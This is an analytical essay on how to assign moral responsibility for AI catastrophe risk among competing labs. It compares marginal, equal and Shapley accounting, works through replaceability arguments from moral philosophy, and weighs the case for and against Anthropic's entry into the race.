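| Any two | 0 | 10 | 1/2 |
| All three | 30 | 10 | 1 |

Marginal contributions alone can't distinguish the top two races, where the labs are very dangerous, from a race in which no lab does anything dangerous. In the bottom race, the contributions add up to 90 points, three times the risk.

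The Shapley share is 10 in every row because the labs are equal and the total is 30. It therefore doesn't show whether a lab could end the danger by leaving, which is what a lab would most want to know.

The degrees of responsibility distinguish the three races, but they aren't shares of a whole, since they add up to 1, 1.5 and 3. They also don't depend on the size of the risk, and would be the same if the total were 3 points. Chockler and Halpern point out another limitation: a voter who decides an election 1–0 has the same degree as each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although most people would say that responsibility is more diffuse in the bigger election. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and mention work on a Shapley version to deal with such cases.

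The measures also differ when the labs are unequal. Suppose A can create the 30 points alone, while B and C can do so only together. All three marginal contributions are zero, and every lab has degree 1/2, since each would make the difference after one other lab left. The Shapley shares are 20 points for A and 5 each for B and C. Baier and colleagues use an example with this structure to argue for Shapley shares. In it, either of two pairs of players could have changed the outcome, and the degree does not reflect that one player belongs to both pairs.

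Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests alternatives. The degree of responsibility could halve with each further change needed to make someone critical, or it could depend on how many different changes would make them critical. Experiments on how people assign responsibility give some support to the original formula, and later ones suggest people also consider the number of ways someone could have mattered.

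These numbers assume that each lab knows which race it is in. When someone doesn't know their situation, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, and call the result the degree of blame. A lab that thought the three races equally likely would have a degree of blame of 11/18, or about 0.6, and an expected marginal contribution of 10 points. So a lab that thinks it is only probably replaceable can't use the argument, even if it accepts the difference premise.

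### When someone else would take the job

Philosophers have mostly discussed the excuse that "someone else will" using examples about jobs. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, treats it as one of several related arguments that one act matters little. He thinks most people don't take it very seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute if one judges decisions mainly by their consequences.

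Glover is much less sympathetic to the related argument that an effect can be too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anybody, but the villagers still go hungry, because tiny harms add up. By the same reasoning, a lab that added only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of human extinction would add about 8 million expected deaths.

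Glover also looks for effects that the excuse leaves out. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe what he calls spirals: a party that loses votes looks like a loser and then loses more, so a vote that can't win a seat may still matter. Glover adds that people who refuse to go along make it easier for others to refuse. These are good reasons to doubt that a lab's choice changes nothing. They don't help if one grants that it changes nothing, but Glover's point that it can be unfair not to do one's part still applies, even when the part makes no difference.

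Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagines George, a chemist who badly needs work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. A theory that judges actions only by their results implies that George should take the job, and Williams doubted that this could be right. Such a theory makes George as responsible for the other man's work as for his own. It also treats his deepest commitments as one more item to weigh, and he could hardly keep those commitments if he saw them that way.

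The best consequentialist reply is that George was presumably committed to a world with fewer such weapons. If he turns down the job, there will be more of them, and the gain is that he didn't make them. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, extends this reasoning to people who want to do good with a career. MacAskill argues that they should consider a lucrative career, even a morally controversial one, and give much of the money away. One of his four reasons is replaceability. If a would-be donor turns down a job in a bank, somebody else will do the same work and probably give away less. He thinks that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that this is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career.

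MacAskill discusses the objections from harm and from integrity, but his main question is which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose. One can accept his answer and still think that a banker shares responsibility for what the bank does.

A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, criticizes this calculation because donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but treat responsibility for the harm as shared. It quotes a Wall Street veteran's view that the people who turned mortgages into securities could not undo the damage by giving away everything they had ever earned. A lab can make the same mistake if it describes its dangerous models as replaceable without asking whether somebody else would also have done its safety research.

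Another weakness of the replaceability argument is that it ignores what the replacement would otherwise do. If George takes the weapons job, the keener chemist may go to another weapons laboratory and take a place that would have gone to someone else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this the iteration effect, and it means that comparing George with the keener chemist alone gives the wrong answer. 80,000 Hours, the careers advice group that Todd and MacAskill founded, later played down replaceability. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises readers to ask for details when someone uses replaceability to claim a small impact.

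In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz rejects the difference premise. In February 1945 more than a thousand Allied aircraft bombed Dresden. The raids would have destroyed the city without any particular crew, so the difference premise implies that no crew was accountable. Kutz thinks every crew was, because each knowingly did its part in a joint act. On his view, people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make. This explains well why the two shooters who had agreed to shoot seem clearly guilty.

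Kutz's principle fits competing labs less well because they have no joint project. He also discusses harms that many people cause without a common plan, such as damage to the environment, but those people are much more loosely connected, and the case for holding each of them accountable is much weaker. The principle applies more strongly inside a lab, where an engineer, an investor and a chief executive work together on purpose, and each is easier to replace than the company is.

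### Knowledge, alternatives and intent

None of these positions makes everyone equally blameworthy. In an example of Chockler and Halpern's, a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills him because he has high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, the degree of blame is 0, but a lawyer can argue that any competent doctor would have known and checked. Leaders of AI companies can't plead ignorance of the danger, because they warn about it themselves. They may honestly not know whether rivals would take their place, but it is convenient for them to believe that rivals would, and they can fairly be expected to check.

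The atomic bomb shows how this belief can be wrong. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, written after three years at OpenAI, Saunders recalls that many physicists joined the Manhattan Project to build the bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Germany would not. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Saunders thinks a lab that races should keep checking how close its competitors are, so that it does not end up racing only itself.

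Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave alternatives out of their definitions. They write that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging him morally requires knowing what else he could have done. A lab usually has more alternatives than staying in the race or closing. Saunders thinks that closing would be unrealistic and wouldn't help, but that a lab could stop making its models more capable and work on the reliability of existing ones. A lab that has never seriously considered this is more to blame than one that tried it and found it unworkable, even if the two have the same causal share.

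Parfit imagines two men who attempt similar murders, one of whom fails by luck. He thinks they are equally guilty, since guilt can't depend on luck. On this view, two labs that release equally risky models for similar reasons would deserve the same blame, even if only one of the models caused a disaster. Someone who thinks actual harm matters would blame the unlucky lab more.

Outsiders can't observe a lab's intentions directly, but they can ask what it would do if its excuse for racing stopped being true. Saunders recommends that anyone in a race write down in advance the conditions for leaving it, such as a lead big enough to make hurrying unnecessary. A lab that joined only because others would otherwise win should find it easy to write down such conditions.

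### Staying, leaving and agreeing

Suppose A really is replaceable and knows it. It is still a cause of the risk by the necessary-part test, and its Shapley share is still 10 points in each of the three races. It also has to answer for its part. The people it endangers can ask why it is building the technology, what it has learned about the dangers and who will pay if something goes wrong. A can't answer any of those questions by saying that someone else would have done it. Similarly, a hired driver who takes part in a robbery can't refuse to explain himself because the gang had another driver ready.

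Replaceability does weaken the case for one lab leaving on its own. If any one lab is enough to create the risk, A's departure removes none of the 30 points. It may also do some harm, as the careful chemist's refusal would. A critic who wants A to close has to show that A is less replaceable than it thinks or that its departure would influence other labs, or rely on a reason like George's.

Reasons like George's can still be good ones for individuals. Saunders resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence in its leadership and decisions, and that reason would hold even if the company had filled his post the next day. It is less clear that a company can have the kind of commitments Williams had in mind. Its founders can, and a founder who could no longer build the technology in good conscience would have a reason to leave, regardless of how leaving affected the risk.

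The duty to seek an agreement becomes more important as a lab can achieve less by leaving the race on its own. In the race where any one lab is enough, only all three labs leaving together could eliminate the risk, and A's departure alone would not reduce it. Saunders argues that labs should at least try to negotiate even if they expect to fail, because trying takes little effort compared with racing and not trying guarantees failure. If a lab justifies building AI by saying that others will build it anyway, its own argument requires it to ask them to stop.

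A lab's departure can also matter without lowering the risk immediately. If the danger arises whenever at least two of the three labs take part, A's departure alone removes none of the 30 points. But once A has left, either B or C could remove all 30 by leaving too, so neither could still claim that the risk would be the same without it.

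## What each accounting says about a safety-focused lab that joins the race

People who found a safety-focused lab usually claim that the world is safer because it joined the race, not just that rivals would take its place if it left. In the three-lab example, this is true of C, whose entry lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%. If C mainly made everyone hurry, its entry might instead raise the chance to 33%, with the rest of the risk table unchanged.

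| C's score, in percentage points | Entry lowers the total to 27 | Entry raises the total to 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | −3 | +3 |
| Equal share | 9 | 11 |
| Shapley share | 3 | 5 |

### Why only the marginal score changes sign

If T is the total risk with all three labs, C's marginal contribution is T − 30, its equal share is T ÷ 3, and its Shapley share is T ÷ 3 − 6. The marginal contribution is positive when T is above 30 and negative when T is below 30, and the whole argument about C is over which is the case. To bring its Shapley share down to zero, C would have to reduce T to 18, removing 12 of the 30 points that A and B create. The equal share is positive as long as there is any risk.

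Marginal accounting assigns the whole effect of C's entry to C, while the other two methods spread it over all three labs. A 6-point difference in the estimate of total risk therefore changes C's equal share and its Shapley share by only 2 points each.

The marginal contribution suits the decision whether to found C. Equal or Shapley shares suit a levy, and under either one C would have to pay whether T was 27 or 33.

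None of the scores determines how much blame a lab's founders deserve. Suppose C's founders had good evidence that A and B would become more careful, and A and B sped up instead. C's marginal contribution is +3, but its founders may deserve little blame. If they never looked for evidence and the risk happened to fall, C's marginal contribution is −3, but they were still reckless.

### What happens to A's and B's shares

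Shapley shares before and after C's entry show who gains from it.

| Shapley share | A and B only | C enters, total 27 | C enters, total 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| C | – | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 33 |

When C's entry lowers the total risk, C still has a positive Shapley share. A's and B's shares fall by 6 points combined, because the total falls by 3 points and another 3 are assigned to C. A Shapley levy would therefore charge C for 3 points of risk even though its entry removed 3, which is a poor way to attract careful labs. The government could pay C a reward for the reduction, but it would first have to show that the reduction was real.

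A's and B's shares also fall when C makes things worse, from 15 to 14 each, because one more lab shares the risk. Under equal shares they would fall further, to 11. A fall in A's share is therefore no evidence that C has helped, and an incumbent that cared only about its own share might welcome a new competitor that raised the danger for everyone.

### Anthropic's reasons for entering

Anthropic made the case for a lab like C in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), arguing that useful safety research needs the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

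Anthropic also described a "difficult trade-off" in which research motivated by safety might speed up dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. The company generally did not publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing models only after the gap with publicly available ones had narrowed.

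This is an argument about whether the lab's marginal contribution to safety research outweighs its marginal contribution to acceleration. The answer depends on how hard the safety problem is, and Anthropic considered three possibilities. If safety is easy, little depends on what Anthropic does. If it takes a lot of work, the company's main contribution is finding and spreading safe methods. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's role is to gather the evidence and warn others. In that case, a lab that has helped to speed up the race does good only if governments and rivals believe its warning and act on it.

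The need for large models doesn't by itself show that the world needed another company, since Anthropic's founders had access to some of the largest models at OpenAI. The argument also depends on the premise that existing labs would not have given safety enough priority.

By 2026 Anthropic was putting more weight on who leads the race. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should think and behave, Anthropic calls its position "peculiar" because it is building what it thinks may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It describes this as "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful developers. By saying "regardless", Anthropic takes the 30% as its baseline and considers only whether C improves on it.

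Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026), applies similar reasoning to a lab already in the race. They think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. They think a pause by one lab would mostly change who is in front, but they expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

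This is a weaker claim than the founding argument, because it could be true even if Anthropic should never have started. It also depends on rivals continuing at full speed. The same article also supports critics to some extent, since it reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but they don't doubt that AI is making Anthropic much faster. The acceleration that counts against the founding argument has probably grown since 2023.

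### Carlsmith: the world with and without Anthropic

Carlsmith judged Anthropic good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it. His main reason was that a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can set an example of good practice, publish safety research on the latest models, demonstrate alarming behaviour in those models, and argue for regulation with some authority. He thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in intensifying the race.

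He gave two reasons to distrust the comparison. It requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead, and some of them might be doing valuable safety work elsewhere. Anthropic has also concentrated many of the field's safety researchers in one company, which he counted among the arguments that it might be harmful overall. He was also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

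In the same essay, Carlsmith writes that Anthropic has "a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in" human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Greg Colbourn, a reader, commented that the essay reads as "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

But Carlsmith's two judgements are compatible, as C's two scores are. C lowers the total by 3 points yet has a Shapley share of 3. A lab can make the world somewhat safer by joining the race and still be one of the most likely causes of a disaster. Carlsmith has not shown, and doesn't claim to have shown, that the marginal figure for Anthropic is negative.

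Carlsmith also separates the company's score from an employee's. He knows people doing safety work at institutions that he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes that they are right to be there. Marginal accounting allows this, since one researcher can lower the risk from a company that raises it. As a rough starting point, however, he expects a worker to strengthen whatever the company is doing, so the exception needs an argument each time. (A chemist like Williams's George might refuse such a job even if the argument succeeded.)

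He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Michael Dickens, another reader, asked what conditions would make that the right choice. A lab that justifies joining the race by claiming that its presence lowers the overall risk should be able to answer, because its presence could later raise the risk instead.

### Karnofsky: rivals would celebrate

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, gave a more confident defence in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said at the outset that he was not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, a co-founder.

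Karnofsky agreed that if every lab wanted to go slowly, one that raced would be part of the problem, like someone who drops litter. But, like Carlsmith, he thought some developers would race regardless, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. In his view, those developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win.

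He did expect one benefit from a withdrawal, a slight slowing of progress, because some people who now make models more capable do so only for the sake of safety and would stop. But he thought that even if everyone in the world who shares his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the overall effect would be bad. This goes further than most defences of Anthropic, because it implies that safety-minded developers as a group, and not just one company, make a negative marginal contribution to risk.

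Karnofsky expects a safety-focused lab to do most of its good by influencing other labs. If it is competitive, it can develop cheap ways to reduce risk that rivals can copy, help start the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, and tell the public what its models are doing. He compared this with campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which many food companies gave in quickly because the change cost them little.

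The comparison also shows that the method works only for measures that place little burden on labs. Karnofsky said that getting the risk down to a low level would require government policy. His description of the rivals is also out of date, since the heads of several leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. If they meant it, rivals would fill less of the gap that Anthropic left than he supposed, and Anthropic's marginal contribution would be higher.

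### Critics of the entry

Some critics say that Anthropic's founders were in effect moderate accelerationists, who spoke about safety while doing more than almost anyone to speed up the technology. By Anthropic's own account, members of its founding team worked out in 2019 how predictably models improve with size, and the team then led the effort to train GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. The critics argue that no other company was ready to spend so much on this approach, and that its success drew the others in. The founders' defenders reply that another lab would soon have done the same. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in speeding up AI in the past.

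Most of this happened at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed, so the score depends on whether one is judging the company or its founders. Suppose C's founders had earlier worked at A, and that without them A and B would have created a 20% risk instead of 30%. C's marginal contribution is 27 − 30, or −3, if counted from its founding, and 27 − 20, or +7, if counted from the start of its founders' work on AI. People defending the decision to found the company can use −3, because the earlier work was already done by then, but anyone asking whether the founders have made the world safer should use +7.

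The critics also say that Anthropic let early supporters believe it would not push the frontier forward. Carlsmith found some evidence that early investors had this impression, and he said that breaking such a commitment would be bad. He also thought the company had made sacrifices to hold back, so its reluctance was real, even if it didn't last. A broken promise would make the founders more culpable but would not change C's share of the risk under any of the three methods.

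#### Fifteen per cent or thirty

Defenders sometimes put the argument in numbers. They say that an employee who thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if another company does should help Anthropic.

The difference of 15 points overstates the benefit, because Anthropic may not build the technology first. If its chance of being first is one in three, the overall risk is one-third of 15% plus two-thirds of 30%, or 25%, so its entry removes 5 points. If an extra competitor makes everyone hurry and raises each lab's danger by a fifth, the total returns to 30% and the benefit is gone. The rivals could also build the same technology a few months later, so being first helps only if it changes what they do next, perhaps by shaping regulation or showing them a safer method.

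Other critics would object even if the 5 points were real. They see no principle that would let Anthropic build something that might kill everyone while forbidding others to. If several people are planning to murder a man, they argue, nobody may join in just because their attempt is less likely to succeed. A defender can answer that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. But Anthropic, unlike the surgeon, does not have the consent of the public it puts at risk, and some of its founders helped to start the race it is responding to.

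No accounting can settle this argument, because the critics reject the idea that lower total risk would justify joining the race. Shapley accounting comes closest to their view, because it doesn't treat the other labs' choices as given when assigning a lab its share of responsibility. But it would still give C a smaller share than A, while the critics apply the same rule to every lab.

#### A resignation and a prospectus

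The objection also comes from inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

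Two people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

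Coxon, Hubinger and Marks broadly agree about the total risk, so a better estimate of it would probably not have kept Coxon at the company. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. This question about duty arises even for someone who accepts that C's marginal contribution is −3, because a 27% risk remains and C's staff are among the few people who might persuade all the labs to reduce it.

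In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions the danger only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. As he reads it, the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A plan that depends on keeping up with the fastest rival leaves little room for delays longer than the six weeks the company announced in November.

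### Mixing two accountings

Each accounting is a defensible answer to some question, but using one for a lab's harm and another for its safety work can distort the result. Two hypothetical versions of C's entry show how large the distortion can be. Both split the total into the danger from AI development and the reduction from the labs' safety work.

| | Without C | With C | C's marginal contribution | C's equal share |
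|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C makes its rivals hurry** | | | | |
| Danger from AI development | 36 | 60 | +24 | +20 |
| Reduction from safety work | −6 | −27 | −21 | −9 |
| Total | 30 | 33 | +3 | +11 |
| **Rivals would replace most of what C does** | | | | |
| Danger from AI development | 45 | 45 | 0 | +15 |
| Reduction from safety work | −15 | −18 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | −3 | +9 |

When C makes its rivals hurry, its score is positive under either method, +3 or +11. But C could accept an equal share of the danger (20 points) and claim full marginal credit for its safety work (21 points). It would then report that it had lowered the risk by 1 point, even though its entry raised the risk by 3.

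The opposite mixture favors a lab that rivals would mostly replace. C could argue that its models add no risk, because others would have built them, and still claim an equal share of the credit for safety research. That share is 6 points, twice the reduction in risk that C actually caused.

Critics can cheat in the same way by mixing the two accountings. In the hurrying case, they could count C's marginal 24 points of danger but give it only an equal share of the safety credit, for a score of +15, which is higher than either consistent answer. In the other case, they could reach +12 by counting an equal share of the danger but only C's marginal 3 points of safety.

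Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets it point out that rivals' models already pose much of the risk. If Anthropic counts harm that way, it should count its safety work the same way. For example, many of its rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. *Two Anthropics* (2026), a blog post on the company's safety mission, points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused them to, because regulatory pressure on all the companies could have had the same effect. Being first is some evidence of influence, but not enough to credit Anthropic with everything the other frameworks achieve.

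### A second careful entrant

The argument for C is open to anybody who is more careful than A and B. Suppose a fourth lab, D, is exactly like C. With A and B alone in the race, D would also lower the risk from 30% to 27%. All four together create a risk of 28%. By the time D arrives, A and B have already taken most of the extra care that a careful rival can get out of them, while D brings new models that could go wrong and competes for the same chips and staff. (The Shapley figures also assume a 15% risk if only C and D are developing, and 24% if they are joined by just one of the ordinary labs.)

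| Labs developing | Total risk | C's marginal contribution | C's equal share | C's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 27 | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| A, B, C and D | 28 | +1 | 7 | 3.25 |

If the founders of C and D each measure their lab's effect against a race between only A and B, each can promise to reduce the risk by 3 points. The promises add up to 6 points, but the two labs together reduce the risk by only 2. D's founders should have compared the risk of 28 with both labs in the race to the risk of 27 with C but not D, and stayed out.

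D's entry also changes C's score from −3 to +1, although C's behavior hasn't changed. Either lab could now lower the risk by leaving, but if both left, it would rise to 30%. Under marginal accounting, each should therefore leave if the other stays, but the method gives no basis for choosing which one. They could bring the risk back to 27% by merging into one careful lab, if the merged lab behaved as C did. Equal shares would hide this problem, since C's share drops from 9 to 7 as the risk rises.

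Real labs may find it hard to admit that they are D. Marks attributed fear of less responsible competitors to AI developers in general. At most one lab can be the most careful, so if every lab races for this reason, most of them have a weaker case than they think. A lab can lower the risk without being the most careful, but it has to be more careful than whatever would take its place, which is harder when other labs are careful too.

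Critics also point out that the series has already begun. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted it. A lab that enters as C can come to resemble A. Suppose C becomes less careful, until it is as dangerous as A and B in every row of the risk table, and three such labs create a 33% risk. C's marginal contribution is then +3, as in the pessimistic case at the start, but its Shapley share rises from 3 to 11, the same as A's and B's.

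A founder's estimate of C's contribution should therefore cover the lab's later years as well as its first. Karnofsky said in 2025 that Anthropic was managing both to compete and to put safety first, but that this might not last. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and they and the employees together can overrule the trust meant to guard its public mission. If he is right, much of Anthropic's future score would depend on whether a few people remain as careful as they were when they left OpenAI.
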